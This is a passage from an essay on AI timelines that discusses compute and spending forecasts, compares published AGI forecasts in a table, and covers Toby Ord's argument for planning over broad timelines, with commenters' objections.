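Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because algorithmic progress slows too. The same reasoning supports the 0.25 in the worked example. If developers go from fivefold annual growth in compute to the 49% a year that better chips alone provide, growth falls by three-quarters, from 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.17. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, growth in effective compute falls from one order of magnitude a year to 0.25.

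Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A simple extrapolation had put a one-month time horizon, at a 50% success rate, in 2029. With the slowdown, the date moves to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates because the models are further from reaching them when growth slows.

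That principle also suggests that the dates are now too late. The extrapolation assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months, but recent estimates are closer to three or four months. At the faster rate, models would reach a one-month horizon before OpenAI's spending was due to slow, so the delay would affect only longer tasks.

The calculation also assumes that compute, not the number or quality of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. It therefore excludes the possibility that shortens Davidson's tail, that AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the time horizon within each family and benchmark. The largest models improved a little less than the slope predicted, and Whitfill and colleagues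 don't consider the evidence decisive.

Spending plans give a more immediate indication. In October 2026, the market research firm TrendForce expected nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion that year, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). After the midterm elections in November, United Daily News reported that TrendForce had lowered its 2027 forecast to $1.46 trillion and expected only $1.67 trillion in 2028. TrendForce cited new American export controls, more cautious investors and the prospect of stricter state rules on data centres.

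On these figures, spending would grow by about 55% in 2027 and 14% in 2028. If computing power per dollar grew by 49% a year, the companies would buy about three times as much new computing power in 2026 as in 2025, but only about 1.7 times as much in 2028 as in 2027. Total installed computing power would keep growing faster than that for a while, since new chips add to the old ones. But these budgets also pay for buildings and other equipment, and higher memory prices could reduce what each dollar buys.

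Other forecasters expect less of a slowdown in 2027. The research firm Gartner predicted that spending on AI servers would rise by 81% that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026). Part of the increase comes from higher memory prices, so not all of the extra spending would buy more computing power. Gartner had also warned in October that companies might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030 if they kept investing at the same pace.

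Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued in 2025 that growth in compute could continue until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025 and require investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The most likely causes of a departure from the trend, according to the report, were a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over a substantial part of research and development. The last would probably speed growth up.

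*Slowdown After 2028* places the change slightly earlier. It calculates that the systems used for the largest training runs become about 160 times more powerful between 2022 and 2026, or about 3.55 times more powerful each year. A single site planned for 2026 could train a model with about 4e27 FLOP, several times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so developers may be able to make their runs larger even if they build more slowly.

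People have predicted a slowdown too early before. In the early 2020s, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that growth in training compute could not continue for long and that a slowdown "may have already begun". It cited the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips, which are still the main reasons people give. The largest training runs have since grown more than a thousandfold from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP. The argument is stronger now because spending is close to 1% of world output, but forecasters should still allow for a slowdown several years later than they expect.

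### How wide current forecasts are

Published forecasts use different definitions, so their dates are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Project's nearest milestone is an Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, reports that the group's dates moved slightly earlier again. The August update also explains that the group uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so this forecast still depends on a compute requirement.

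Kokotajlo's dates for more capable systems are later and far more uncertain. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050.

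| Forecast | What has to happen | Median | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | not given here |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | not given here |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | not given here |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and doubles the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
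| Davidson's simulation | AI that could automate all cognitive work | 2043 | 10% by 2029, 89% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | 80% chance that it happens by 2100 |

The dates in the table come from the July 2026 listings on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Its stricter question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car from instructions. This and the other differences between the two definitions account for the four-year gap between their dates.

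The last row comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. Someone who shared the panel's median views would see an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80% × 50%, or 40%, so their own median would be later than 2050. Comparing 2050 directly with Kokotajlo's 2030 therefore understates the gap between the two forecasts, although the panel's demanding definition of AGI accounts for some of that gap.

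Even the forecasts with the earliest medians have long tails. Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI is only three years after the early end of his 80% range, but at least 20 years before the late end. A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that the forecasts for superintelligence are wider still. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's runs from 2028 to 2165. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord notes that their distributions had the same shape and overlapped considerably.

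### Planning over a broad range

Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. So many well-informed people disagree that someone with a narrow forecast would have to believe nearly all of them were mistaken. Many of those who disagree have broad forecasts themselves. He thinks summarising a forecast as a single number makes the disagreement look larger than it is. People who worry about the next few years emphasise that transformative AI could arrive soon, while sceptics emphasise that it will probably take longer, and both claims can be true of the same distribution.

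Planning only for the most likely period can also fail. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A plan that worked only for the next term, the most likely one, would fail about two-thirds of the time. Ord thinks governments can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't until the events are under way. He recommends that governments, universities and civil society do more to hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared.

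Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem. Some of the most valuable projects, such as founding a research field or training students, take five years or more to produce results. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of its value. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time once they consider how soon transformative AI might arrive.

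If transformative AI arrives late, the world will be different by then. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulators. Ord concludes that people should be more open to policies that could not succeed now and less willing to tailor their plans to whoever is in charge today. He also concludes that they should avoid claims that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for another decade.

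One commenter agreed with much of this but thought that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. The commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter argued that if transformative AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the risks, the danger will be greater, and plans will be easier to make because less will have changed. Most importantly, the commenter expected work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI arrives soon. For example, a method for monitoring today's AI systems might still help in 2040, but a research field that needs ten years to grow wouldn't be ready by 2029.

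If automated AI research counts as the deadline, a five-year project keeps 80% of its value on Ord's forecast and about half on the commenter's. The project is therefore worth only 1.6 times as much on Ord's forecast, whereas a person's best project can easily be several times better than their second-best. So the disagreement depends less on the commenter's dates than on how much difference an extra person makes in each case and how well the work transfers.

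The claim about transfer seems right for much technical research, but another reader doubted that work for short timelines does little harm if AI takes longer. AI companies have argued that safety-minded developers need to be at the forefront because powerful AI may come soon, and this reader objected that those developers then advance the forefront. A third commenter thought Ord was wrong that people already hedge enough against early arrival, since too few were trying to delay it.

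Other readers objected to Ord's definition of transformative AI because the point at which AI could take over the world might come years before or after it doubles the rate of scientific progress. Ord accepted this but said he was forecasting a deadline for work on AI risk. A precise milestone such as automating 99% of remote jobs might depend on the last few jobs, perhaps ones the law reserves for people, and these have little to do with when that work has to be finished.
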